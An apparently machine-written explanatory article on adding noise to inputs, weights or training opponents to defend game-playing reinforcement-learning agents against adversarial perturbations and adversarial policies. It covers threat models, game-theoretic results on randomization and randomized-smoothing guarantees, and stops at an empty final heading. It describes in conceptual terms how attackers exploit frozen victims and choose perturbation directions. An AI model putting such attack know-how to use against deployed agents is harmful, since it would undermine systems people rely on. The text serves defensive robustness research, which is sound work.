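# Noise in inputs and parameters as a defence for game-playing AI

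## The attacker, the victim and the places where noise can be added

Many of the strongest game-playing programs, or agents, use neural networks that learned by playing, and some play better than any human. They can still lose badly when an attacker designs an opponent, or a small change to their input, to make them blunder. Even the Go engine KataGo has lost to such opponents. One proposed defence is to add random numbers, called noise, to what the agent observes, to the weights of its network or to the opponents it trains against. An attack tuned to the agent's exact behaviour may then fail because that behaviour varies. Whether it fails depends on what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows about the noise.

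### How a game agent learns

In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game used in many of the experiments, the agent receives an image of the screen at each step, its *observation*. It then moves its paddle or leaves it still, which is its *action*. It gets a *reward* of 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. The game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so final scores run from −21 to 21. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network that takes pixels as input and outputs a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning fits the network's weights by trial and error. The agent plays, and the training algorithm works out which actions led to more reward than usual and changes the weights to make those actions more probable.

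In mathematical terms the agent faces a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. (Most algorithms also shrink later rewards slightly, so that they count for less.)

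In Pong the game program controls the other paddle, which never learns. Go and robot wrestling are *two-player zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the agent needs a proper second player to practise against. In *self-play* that player is a current or older copy of the agent, so the opposition improves as the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that had trained against random old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Self-play leaves a gap in the agent's training, though, because the agent only meets the sort of opponent that self-play produces.

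*Exploitability* measures how much a policy can lose through gaps like this. For a policy $\pi$, let $b(\pi)$ be the *best response*, the opponent that holds $\pi$ to its lowest expected score, and let $v^*$ be the score an optimal player can guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

and average it over the two players. An optimal policy has a shortfall of zero. The measure is blunt: as they point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. It is also out of reach in big games, since finding $b(\pi)$ exactly means going through the whole game tree, and Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. So researchers train an opponent against the agent and see how well it does, which gives a lower bound. An opponent that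 wins proves a weakness. One that fails may simply have trained badly.

### Two threat models

In the first threat model, the adversary tampers with the victim's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise this model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the game is in state $s$, the adversary shows the victim $\nu(s)$. The victim acts on $\nu(s)$, but the game continues from $s$. In Pong, for example, the adversary can change the image of the ball that the victim sees, but not the ball's actual position. The adversary must pick $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$ of near neighbours of $s$, because without this limit it could blank the screen.

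The usual limit caps the change to each input number at some $\varepsilon$. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attack DreamerV3, an agent that acts through a learned internal model of its surroundings, on Pong and two other tasks. Its observation is a 64-by-64 colour image, 12,288 numbers in all. The attacker may shift each by up to 24 of the 255 brightness levels and can touch nothing else. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, cap the total over a whole game instead:

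$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \lVert \varepsilon_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the change at step $t$. This lets the adversary save its budget for the moments that matter, such as when the ball nears the paddle, and base each change on everything that has happened so far.

In the second threat model, the adversary is the other player and can influence what the victim sees only through its own moves. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is closer to most real situations. They give the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road but cannot edit the pixels. They call an opponent trained under this threat model an *adversarial policy*. It wins by leading one particular victim into blunders, and in some of their robot contests it won without standing up.

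Tampering is bounded by $\varepsilon$, so a defender can choose noise of a comparable size and try to make the policy insensitive to changes that small. This insensitivity does not obviously help against an adversarial opponent, which is not limited by $\varepsilon$. The opponent can lie on the floor or build a bizarre position on the board, and the resulting observation may be far from anything in the victim's training.

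### Why a frozen victim makes the attacker's job easier

Two agents that learn at the same time each face a moving target. Most attacks avoid this by *freezing* the victim: its weights stay put while the adversary trains. Write $a_\alpha$ for the adversary's action, $a_v$ for the victim's and $\pi_v$ for the victim's policy. In the two-player game the next state $s'$ depends on both actions. With the victim frozen, $a_v$ is just a draw from a fixed distribution, and averaging over it gives

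$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v).$$

The left-hand side is the transition rule of an ordinary single-player problem. The victim has become part of the environment, on a par with gravity or the bounce of the ball, and the attacker can run any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. (If the victim has a memory, the state has to include its contents.)

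Attacking a fixed victim takes relatively little training. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims, with a reward only at the end of each game. The adversary could sample the victim's actions but had no access to its weights. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, reports that a compact network is enough for the best-response agent because its opponents no longer change.

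Observation attacks reduce to a single-agent problem in the same way. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) describe an adversary whose action is the doctored observation and whose reward is the negative of the victim's. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the attack as a single-agent problem, so that the adversary can plan its changes over long stretches of play.

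The reduction still holds when the victim is noisy. The sum above already averages over random actions, so a victim that draws fresh noise from a fixed distribution at every step is simply another $\pi_v$. The attacker may need more games to tell good moves from lucky ones, but it still faces a single-player problem with fixed rules. A victim that kept learning during the attack would change those rules. Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is nevertheless realistic, because it is standard practice in safety-critical systems to validate a model and then freeze it.

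### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Noise and attacks of the same size can have very different effects. Take an observation of $d$ numbers, and suppose a border in the space of observations separates those where the policy picks "up" from those where it picks "down". Close up, the border looks flat. If it lies at distance $r$, an attacker who knows its direction needs a push of length $r$. A random push of length $L$ is spread over all $d$ directions, so the part pointing at the border is typically only about $L/\sqrt{d}$, and the push has to be about $r\sqrt{d}$ long to cross. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this scaling for flat borders and for curved ones with small enough curvature. For the 12,288-number image above, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 111, so a random push has to be about 111 times as long as the attacker's.

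*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect on image classifiers. Attacks on one large ImageNet network succeeded on 94 per cent of test images. When each vulnerable image was given 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the length of the successful attack, only 2.5 per cent of the images changed label under any of them. As the argument predicts, the figure was much higher in a lower dimension. The same treatment flipped 57 per cent on a simpler task with 28-by-28 pictures of clothing, where $d$ is about 190 times lower.

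Game agents show the same gap, less cleanly. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied random noise and attacks under the same size limit. These are average scores, over five games each, for a DQN, a network that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring:

| Game | Untouched | Random noise | Strongest attack |
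|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21.0 |
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 7 |

In Pong, nearly all the harm comes from the attacker's choice of direction. In Space Invaders and BeamRider, random noise alone cost the agent more than half its score, so a defender who added noise of that size to this agent's inputs would cause much of the harm that an attacker would. This seems to depend on the agent as much as the game. The score of a BeamRider agent trained with another algorithm, A2C, fell only from 15,222 to 14,939 under random noise of the same size, but dropped below 200 under attack.

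A good score under random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack, and training with such noise will seldom expose an agent to the directions that hurt it. Sutton and colleagues found that training image classifiers on noisy pictures greatly reduced their accuracy and barely reduced their susceptibility to attack. Smoothing instead uses noise to blur the decision border, so that a small shift of the input can change the action probabilities only a little, even if the noise never hits a harmful direction.

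### Where the noise goes, and when

A defender can put noise in four places.

- The victim's inputs. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a test suite for attacks and defences, place it after the attack and before the policy: the attacker alters the observation, the defence adds Gaussian noise, and only then does the network read it.
- The victim's weights. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018) tests agents for three Atari games with NoisyNet, a design that puts random noise into the network's parameters, so that the same image can produce different outputs.
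- The victim's actions. Many policies have this noise already, because they put out probabilities and the agent draws its action from them. A defender can add more.
- The opponent the victim trains against, whose moves, inputs or weights the defender can perturb to make the practice more varied.

Noise on a practice opponent can only be used in training. The other kinds can be used in training, in play or in both, with different effects. Noise in training affects which weights the agent ends up with. If the defender then switches it off, the attacker faces a frozen policy with no added randomness. For example, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, retrained a Pong agent with random noise on every frame, froze it and then attacked it. Noise in play leaves the learned weights unchanged and makes each decision less predictable, but it usually lowers clean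 reward if the agent never trained with it.

The phrase "noise on the opponent" is ambiguous. It can mean noise in the inputs, weights or actions of the agent under attack, which is the attacker's opponent, or noise in an opponent that the defender practises against. From here on, "the victim" always means the attacked agent, and "noise on the opponent" means noise in a practice opponent while the victim trains.

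### Fixed and adaptive attacks

If an adversary learns to beat a victim without noise, then loses to the same victim with noise added, the noise has stopped a *fixed attack*. The victim may be more robust, or it may equally be that the adversary had learned a trick that works only under narrow conditions and would find a broader one with a little more training. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an *adaptive attack*, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. For game agents, it makes sense to also count an adversary that retrains against the noisy victim, even if it hasn't been told about the noise, because the training games reveal the noise's effects.

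*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and later work on published defences supports this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried to test against adaptive attacks themselves.

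Retraining the attacker once with default settings is not enough either. Andam and colleagues ran 432 configurations of one learned observation attack against six defended agents and selected the strongest 5 per cent for each agent. The six sets had little overlap, so an attacker tuned on one defence can make another look robust when it isn't. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Ranking by mean or median score put an agent that collapsed under some attackers in first place, ahead of one that never did. Exploitability depends on how an agent performs against its worst opponent, so agents should be compared by their lowest scores.

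Even an adaptive attacker that knows or has learned the distribution of the noise cannot know the next draw.

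## What game theory says about randomizing against an informed opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, it matters a great deal that the opponent cannot predict the next move. Score a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. An agent that always plays rock loses 1 per game to an opponent that always plays paper. Now let the agent choose uniformly among the three moves in a fraction $e$ of its games and play rock in the rest. Against paper the random games average out to zero and the others still lose 1, so the average loss per game is

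$$(1-e)\cdot 1 + e\cdot 0 = 1-e.$$

With 10 per cent noise the agent loses 0.9. Paper remains the best reply for every $e$ below 1, even for an opponent that knows about the noise. Since an optimal player guarantees a score of 0, $1-e$ is also the agent's exploitability, which reaches zero only when the agent plays completely at random.

Go and chess are different, because both players see the whole position and move in turn. Finite games of this kind have an optimal deterministic strategy, and an agent that follows it gains nothing by hiding its next move. Suppose such an agent is winning, but must get through 20 positions in which only one legal move in ten keeps the win. It knows the right moves, but noise makes 5 per cent of its moves uniformly random. Nine random moves in ten are errors, so it errs with probability $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$ in each position and keeps the win through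 all 20 with probability $0.955^{20}$, or about 40 per cent. Even 1 per cent noise would cut its chances to about 83 per cent.

If a flawed policy plays a losing move in one of those positions and an attacker has learned to steer the game there, a random move could in principle avoid the loss. With the numbers above, this happens 0.5 per cent of the time, which does little to offset the risk in other positions. However, noise in a network's inputs or weights need not make all legal moves equally likely. It mostly changes the choice when the network rates two moves about equally, so it may do less harm than choosing moves uniformly at random, and avoid the loss more often.

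Tampering with observations makes even a game like Pong resemble rock-paper-scissors, because the attacker has to choose a doctored image without knowing what noise the victim will draw.

### The distribution and the draw

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the noise turns the victim's policy into version $x$, and let $u(x,y)$ be the attacker's payoff from attack $y$ against that version. An attacker who knows the distribution $p$, but not the draw, can obtain

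$$\max_y \sum_x p(x)\,u(x,y).$$

An attacker facing a frozen victim, even one that randomizes, has an ordinary maximisation problem and doesn't need to randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that a known mixture of classifiers always has a deterministic best attack, which sends each input to one particular altered input.

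An attacker who also knows the draw faces a deterministic agent every time and can choose a separate attack for each version:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\max_y u(x,y).$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. Against uniform rock-paper-scissors, the first is 0 and the second is 1. The difference between them is the most protection that keeping the draw secret can give. A program that restarts its random number generator from the same seed in every game may lose that protection, because an attacker can learn the sequence by playing.

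In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has complete access to the classifier and can query it without limit, but doesn't know the random draws. They measure the attacker's average success. They note that randomness looks worse if the attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. A Go player who can set several traps in one game, and needs only one decisive blunder, is closer to this second case.

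### Mixed strategies and noise around one policy

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over policies, and the standard choice in game theory is the distribution with the best worst case. Adding noise to one policy also produces a distribution over policies, but nobody has chosen its weights with the opponent in mind. The difference doesn't show in plain rock-paper-scissors, because uniform play is optimal there. If a win with rock counts 2, however, the optimal mixture is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, which guarantees an average score of at least 0. Uniform play loses a third of a point per game to an opponent that always plays rock. An agent that starts from rock and plays a uniformly random move with probability $e$ has its best worst case at $e = 3/4$, where it can still lose a quarter of a point per game, and any further noise makes the worst case worse.

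In realistic problems, the optimal mixture can be very different from random variations on the best single policy. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who must tell attackers from ordinary users. Attackers weigh the reward of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs detections against false alarms. The defender has to randomize, but only over a small set of simple rules, each of which flags any behaviour whose reward to an attacker exceeds some threshold. The weight on each rule depends mainly on how steeply the attacker's reward rises at that threshold. Adding noise to the parameters of one good detector would be unlikely to produce this set of rules, let alone the right weights.

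In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide work on image classifiers in the same way. They judge that noise injection works in practice but generally lacks guarantees (smoothing is the main exception), while methods based on mixed strategies usually have guarantees but only in restricted settings. Their own algorithm, which is much more complex than adding noise to an input, keeps a small weighted set of networks. In each round it trains every network on the current attacks and shifts weight towards those with lower loss, while the attacker samples new perturbations that do well against the average of past mixtures. They prove that an idealised, continuous-time version approaches the optimal mixture, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the running time.

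### Classification as a game

A policy that receives an image altered by an attacker has much the same task as an image classifier, because both must give the right output for every image the attacker could produce. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which make a single decision and for which all errors are equally bad, so it applies more directly to one step of a game than to a whole game.

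Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, set up a zero-sum game between a defender, who picks a two-class classifier, and an adversary, who may move each data point by a limited distance. The adversary incurs a small penalty $c$ for each point moved, which represents computing effort or the risk of discovery. (Results are similar when the penalty depends on the distance moved.) They prove that this game has no *pure Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no single classifier and single attack are best replies to each other.

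In the proof, the adversary and the defender respond to each other in turn. The adversary's best reply is to push every point that is close enough to the decision border just across it and leave the rest alone. The strip on the "positive" side of the border then holds only negative points, and the strip on the other side holds only positive ones. The defender's best reply is therefore to swap the labels in the two strips, which defeats the old attack but allows a different one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never be a perfect defence, because there is always another best attack against a classifier that has adapted to the previous one.

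The paper's second theorem shows that mixing helps. Let $h_1$ be any deterministic classifier, and let $h_2$ be the best reply to the best attack on $h_1$. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $q$ and $h_2$ otherwise. If $q$ is below 1 but above both $c$ and $1-c$, the adversary's best net payoff is strictly lower against the mixture than against $h_1$ alone. A diagram of points on either side of a border illustrates the idea. The plain classifier is open to 8 successful attacks. Adversarial training moves the border, which prevents 5 attacks and creates 4, leaving 7. With an even mixture, 2 of the old attacks always work, 6 work half the time and 3 new ones work half the time, for an average of $2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5$.

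This theorem depends heavily on the penalty $c$ that the attacker incurs for tampering. An attack that fools only $h_2$ isn't worth making, because it works with probability $1-q$, which is less than $c$. An attack that fools only $h_1$ is still worthwhile, but its expected payoff falls from $1-c$ to $q-c$. An attacker who incurs no penalty, which is the usual assumption for game agents, would not be deterred. The theorem also sets no minimum on the gain and does not guarantee that a trained approximation to $h_2$ will work. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that mixtures built with existing methods proved more vulnerable than their inventors first claimed.

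Meunier and colleagues drop the cost and let both sides randomize. In their worked example, half the data is at 0 on a line and belongs to class −1. The other half belongs to class +1 and is split equally between the points −1 and 1. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "+1" only to the left of −1/2, the other only to the right of 1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. If the defender chooses between them by coin toss, the adversary can still get both outer groups misclassified by moving them to 0. But it must move a point that starts at 0 left to fool one classifier or right to fool the other, so the attack on that point works only half the time. The error rate under attack therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

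If the adversary always moved the middle points to the right, the defender could respond by always using the first classifier, and errors would drop to 1/2. So the adversary should toss a coin too. Neither side can then gain by switching between the options it has, which makes this a *mixed Nash equilibrium*. For a general class of problems, with any number of classes, Meunier and colleagues prove that

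$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\; L(\mu,Q) \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\; L(\mu,Q),$$

where $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over classifiers, $Q$ is the data after a possibly random attack and $L$ is the average loss. The left side is the outcome when the defender commits first and the adversary responds; on the right the order is reversed. Because the two are equal, a defender who uses the best mixture loses nothing by publishing it, provided the draws stay secret. (In some cases the defender can only come arbitrarily close to the best mixture.) A defence that works only while its noise distribution is secret is therefore relying on something other than good mixing.

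### When a deterministic classifier does as well

None of this means that randomness is necessary. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues work out how much a mixture gains over its own members. For each data point, take the share of classifiers in the mixture that an attacker could fool one at a time, and subtract the largest share that a single altered input could fool together. They call the result the *matching penny gap*, after the coin game in which one player wins by matching the other. Write $R$ for the error rate under attack and $\pi$ for the gap at a data point. Then

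$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average } R \text{ of its members} - \text{average } \pi.$$

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the distance between the average member and the best one.

The gap can be as large as 1 when a data point is surrounded by straight borders in every direction, each belonging to a different classifier and just within the attacker's reach. The attacker can defeat any one of these classifiers, but no single push defeats more than one, so a mixture spread over all of them has an error rate of zero. At the other extreme, classifiers with parallel borders have no gap, because the push that fools one also fools every other vulnerable one. Adding noise to an input has the same effect as shifting the border, and shifted copies of a flat border are parallel. So wherever the border is close to flat at the scale of the noise and the attack, an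 agent that acts on one noisy observation gains almost nothing from the attacker not knowing the draw. Noise in the weights can also tilt the border, so it could produce a gap.

For two classes they prove a stronger result. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a random classifier answers "1" to input $x$. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h^t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers "1" exactly when $h(x) > t$. For the usual kinds of random classifier,

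$$R(h) = \int_0^1 R(h^t)\,dt \;\ge\; \inf_t R(h^t).$$

Running the random classifier is equivalent to drawing a threshold $t$ uniformly and applying $h^t$. For every $t$, the attacker's best move is to push $h(x)$ as far as possible in the wrong direction, so keeping $t$ secret doesn't hinder the attacker. The random classifier therefore does only as well as the average of the deterministic classifiers, and at least one threshold must do at least that well.

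The coin-toss example of Meunier and colleagues illustrates the theorem. Their mixture answers "+1" half the time for inputs below −1/2 or above 1/2, and never for inputs in between. A threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that is wrong on everything under attack, while a threshold of 1/2 or more gives one that always answers "−1" and is wrong on half the data, whatever the attacker does. The two error rates average 3/4, exactly the mixture's error rate, and the better classifier's error rate is 1/2. The mixture was an equilibrium only because the defender had just two classifiers to choose from.

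When the randomness comes from input noise, $h^t$ is a smoothed classifier, which compares the proportion of noise draws that give a particular answer with the threshold $t$. So, with two classes and the right threshold, smoothing is at least as robust as acting on a single noisy copy. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input while keeping their performance. However, computing $h(x)$ exactly would require infinitely many noisy copies. The deterministic classifier may also be more complicated than any single network of the original kind, so a defender with a limited family of networks could still gain by choosing among them at random.

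The theorem of Pinot and colleagues, that some mixture beats any deterministic classifier, is compatible with this one because it assumes a penalty for attacking. That penalty can make an attack not worth attempting when its chance of success falls, whereas an attacker who faces no penalty always makes the best attack available.

The theorem fails with three or more classes, and most game agents have more than two actions. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any point to a place that one of its neighbours can also reach. A deterministic classifier can give only one answer there, so it cannot protect two neighbours at once. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, and its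 error rate under attack is at least 3/5. A random classifier can choose between the two neighbours' labels with equal probability at each shared place. Each point then gets the right answer at least half the time, and the error rate falls to 1/2.

They construct other cases in which the benefit of randomizing approaches 1/2. They also prove that the benefit is zero unless the overlaps have one of a few particular structures, such as a ring of more than three points. No one has shown how often the observations of a trained game agent have such a structure. An agent with many actions could need randomness to be optimally robust, but the randomness would have to be at the right overlaps.

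### Opponents who make mistakes

Two other ideas from game theory involve noise in the opponent's choices. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* because ordinary equilibria can prescribe arbitrary behaviour in positions that no sensible opponent would allow to arise. His approach uses altered versions of the game in which every player must choose each possible move with at least some tiny probability, as if by a slip of the hand. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) defines a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium as the limit of a sequence of equilibria of these altered games as the probabilities shrink to zero.

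A small zero-sum game shows what this accomplishes. The numbers are the agent's payoffs:

| Agent's plan | Opponent replies correctly | Opponent blunders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp | 0 | 1 |
| Trap | −0.1 | 5 |

The best score the agent can guarantee is 0, and both the quiet and the sharp plan guarantee it. If the opponent blunders with even a tiny probability, sharp earns more than quiet, so the trembling-hand refinement selects sharp. The agent's worst case is still 0, so its exploitability has not changed. More generally, *Mistakes in Games* (2019) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the trembling-hand perfect equilibria are exactly the equilibria that use no dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against everything and better against something. The refinement chooses among strategies that already guarantee as much as any strategy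 can, so it cannot raise the guaranteed score.

The benefit comes against weaker opponents. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) suggests that refinements could help superhuman game programs exploit their opponents' errors. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds another refinement that a computer can find efficiently. In this refinement, worse mistakes are much rarer than milder ones, while in another that can be found efficiently, only the opponent makes mistakes. In the 2026 model, a player also allows for its own future slips, which can change an earlier decision. An agent with noise in its actions has good reason to do the same and avoid positions, like the 20 above, where one slip loses the game. There is a similar reason to train against noisy opponents, since their errors lead to positions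 that a strong opponent would avoid.

*Quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed into an equilibrium theory in 1995, gives mistakes a definite size that doesn't shrink to zero. In the standard version a player whose options have expected payoffs $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ chooses option $j$ with probability

$$\sigma_j = \frac{\exp(\lambda U_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda U_k)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the best response. In the small game above, an opponent with $\lambda = 1$ that sees the agent's plan before replying blunders 27 per cent of the time against the sharp plan, but only 0.6 per cent against the trap, where a blunder is far worse for the opponent. The agent averages 0.27 with the sharp plan and $-0.07$ with the trap. Against a much sloppier opponent, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the trap averages 1.81 and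 the sharp plan only 0.48.

An agent that switches to the trap is no longer playing an optimal strategy, because a careful opponent can hold it to −0.1. So quantal response selects among optimal strategies only in the limit of large $\lambda$. At any finite $\lambda$, following it can mean giving up some of the guaranteed score to exploit errors. Neither theory yields a higher guarantee than an ordinary optimal strategy. Both were designed for error-prone opponents, and an adversary trained to find the victim's worst case is close to the opposite.

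Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, tested what happens when a defender misjudges how rational the attacker is. The defender places decoys on a computer network of 8 or 16 machines, and the attacker sees the probabilities but not the actual placement. A placement optimised against a quantal attacker did better than the standard one, which assumes a perfect attacker, in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed $\lambda$ and true $\lambda$. In the 36 combinations for one 16-machine network, the margins ran from 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent across 25 variants of the game, which are hard to reconcile with margins of less than 1 per cent.

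They attribute the advantage to ties. The standard placement leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker, on the assumption that the attacker will pick the one that hurts the defender least. A quantal attacker spreads its choices evenly over them. Under an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the standard plan for the 16-machine network was expected to score −63 but scored about −80. The quantal placement also did well against attackers who made other kinds of error, beating the standard one against 12 of 18 simulated attackers. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the standard placement against attackers who concentrated on the single best target.

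This advantage requires a game that is not zero-sum, where two targets can be worth the same to the attacker but different amounts to the defender. Go and Pong are zero-sum, so attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, and it doesn't matter which one the attacker chooses.

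## Mathematical guarantees from adding noise to observations

Game theory describes the best a defender could do, but not how well a particular network will hold up. *Randomized smoothing* can provide a guarantee for a particular network against attacks on its observations. The defender runs the network on noisy copies of its input and uses the results to prove a limit on the harm that any sufficiently small change can do. The proof treats the network as a black box. It covers every attack within the size limit, including those not yet invented, and holds even if the attacker knows both the network and the noise distribution.

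### Smoothing a classifier

Suppose a classifier labels pictures as cats or dogs, and we add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The *smoothed classifier* gives whichever label the original gives most often under this noise. For example, the original might label 90 per cent of one picture's noisy copies "cat". An attacker who shifts the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "cat" labels cannot change much.

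The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two probability distributions apart, identifies the worst case. It is a flat border at right angles to the shift, with 90 per cent of the original cloud on the "cat" side. Since 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations, this border is $1.28\sigma$ from the centre of the cloud, and the attacker must shift the picture at least that far before "dog" can win the vote. This distance is the picture's *certified radius*. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate the general theorem, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. If the top label has probability at least $p_1$ and the runner-up at most $p_2$, the radius is

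$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The noise has to be much larger than the changes it protects against. An 84-by-84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels, so the noise typically has a total length of $\sigma\sqrt{7056} = 84\sigma$, about 66 times the radius of $1.28\sigma$. Even with smoothing, a deliberately chosen change is more effective than a random one of the same size.

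### An adversary that reacts

One could try to treat a whole game as a single large input by joining all its observations together. If the adversary had to choose every change before the game began, the classifier theorem would apply, because the changes would shift the centre of a single Gaussian distribution.

But an adversary can adapt its attack to what the agent does. Suppose it leaves the first observation alone and watches the agent's action, which reveals something about the noise the agent has just drawn. If the noise pushed the agent towards a bad position, the adversary uses its budget on the second observation, and otherwise it does nothing. The distribution of the second noisy observation is then shifted in some games and not in others, depending on the first draw, so the combined distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues use a two-step example of this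 kind to show why the classifier theorem cannot simply carry over.

Their method, *policy smoothing*, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before passing it to the policy. The agent acts on this single noisy copy, so the method needs no extra runs of the network. The adversary has the total budget $B$ described earlier, and may know past noise draws but not the current one.

The proof replaces the adversary with a series of simpler ones, each with a worst case at least as bad as the one before. The first replacement is deterministic, since an attacker gains nothing by randomizing against a fixed noise distribution. The proof can also assume that the adversary uses its whole budget. It then works backwards from the end of the game, starting with the last two observations that the adversary changes. Given everything that came before, the noise in these two observations is distributed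 the same way in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the combined length of the two changes. The adversary can therefore move all of that length into one number of the earlier observation and leave the later one unchanged. Repeating this step moves the entire budget into the first number of the first observation.

What remains is the classifier problem with a shift of length $B$. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget

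$$\Pr(\text{success}) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Success" can mean any yes-or-no outcome, such as winning or scoring at least 10 points. For $p = 0.9$ and $B = \sigma$, the bound is $\Phi(1.28 - 1) = \Phi(0.28)$, or about 0.61. Other values are:

| Success without an attack | $B/\sigma = 0.5$ | $B/\sigma = 1$ | $B/\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
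| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

More noise lowers $B/\sigma$, but it also lowers $p$ because the agent sees less clearly. Suppose that doubling $\sigma$ reduced an agent's unattacked success from 0.9 to 0.8. The guarantee would rise from 0.24 to 0.44 against a budget of twice the old $\sigma$, but fall from 0.78 to 0.72 against a budget of half the old $\sigma$. So the best amount of noise depends on the size of attack the defender expects.

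Putting the whole perturbation into the first pixel is the worst case over all possible games and policies. It is seldom the best way to attack a real agent, but Kumar and colleagues construct a game where the worst case occurs. The game lasts one step, and the agent gets the reward only if the first number of its noisy observation falls below a threshold. An attack of size $B$ reduces the success rate exactly to the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the game or the policy.

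### Tests on four tasks

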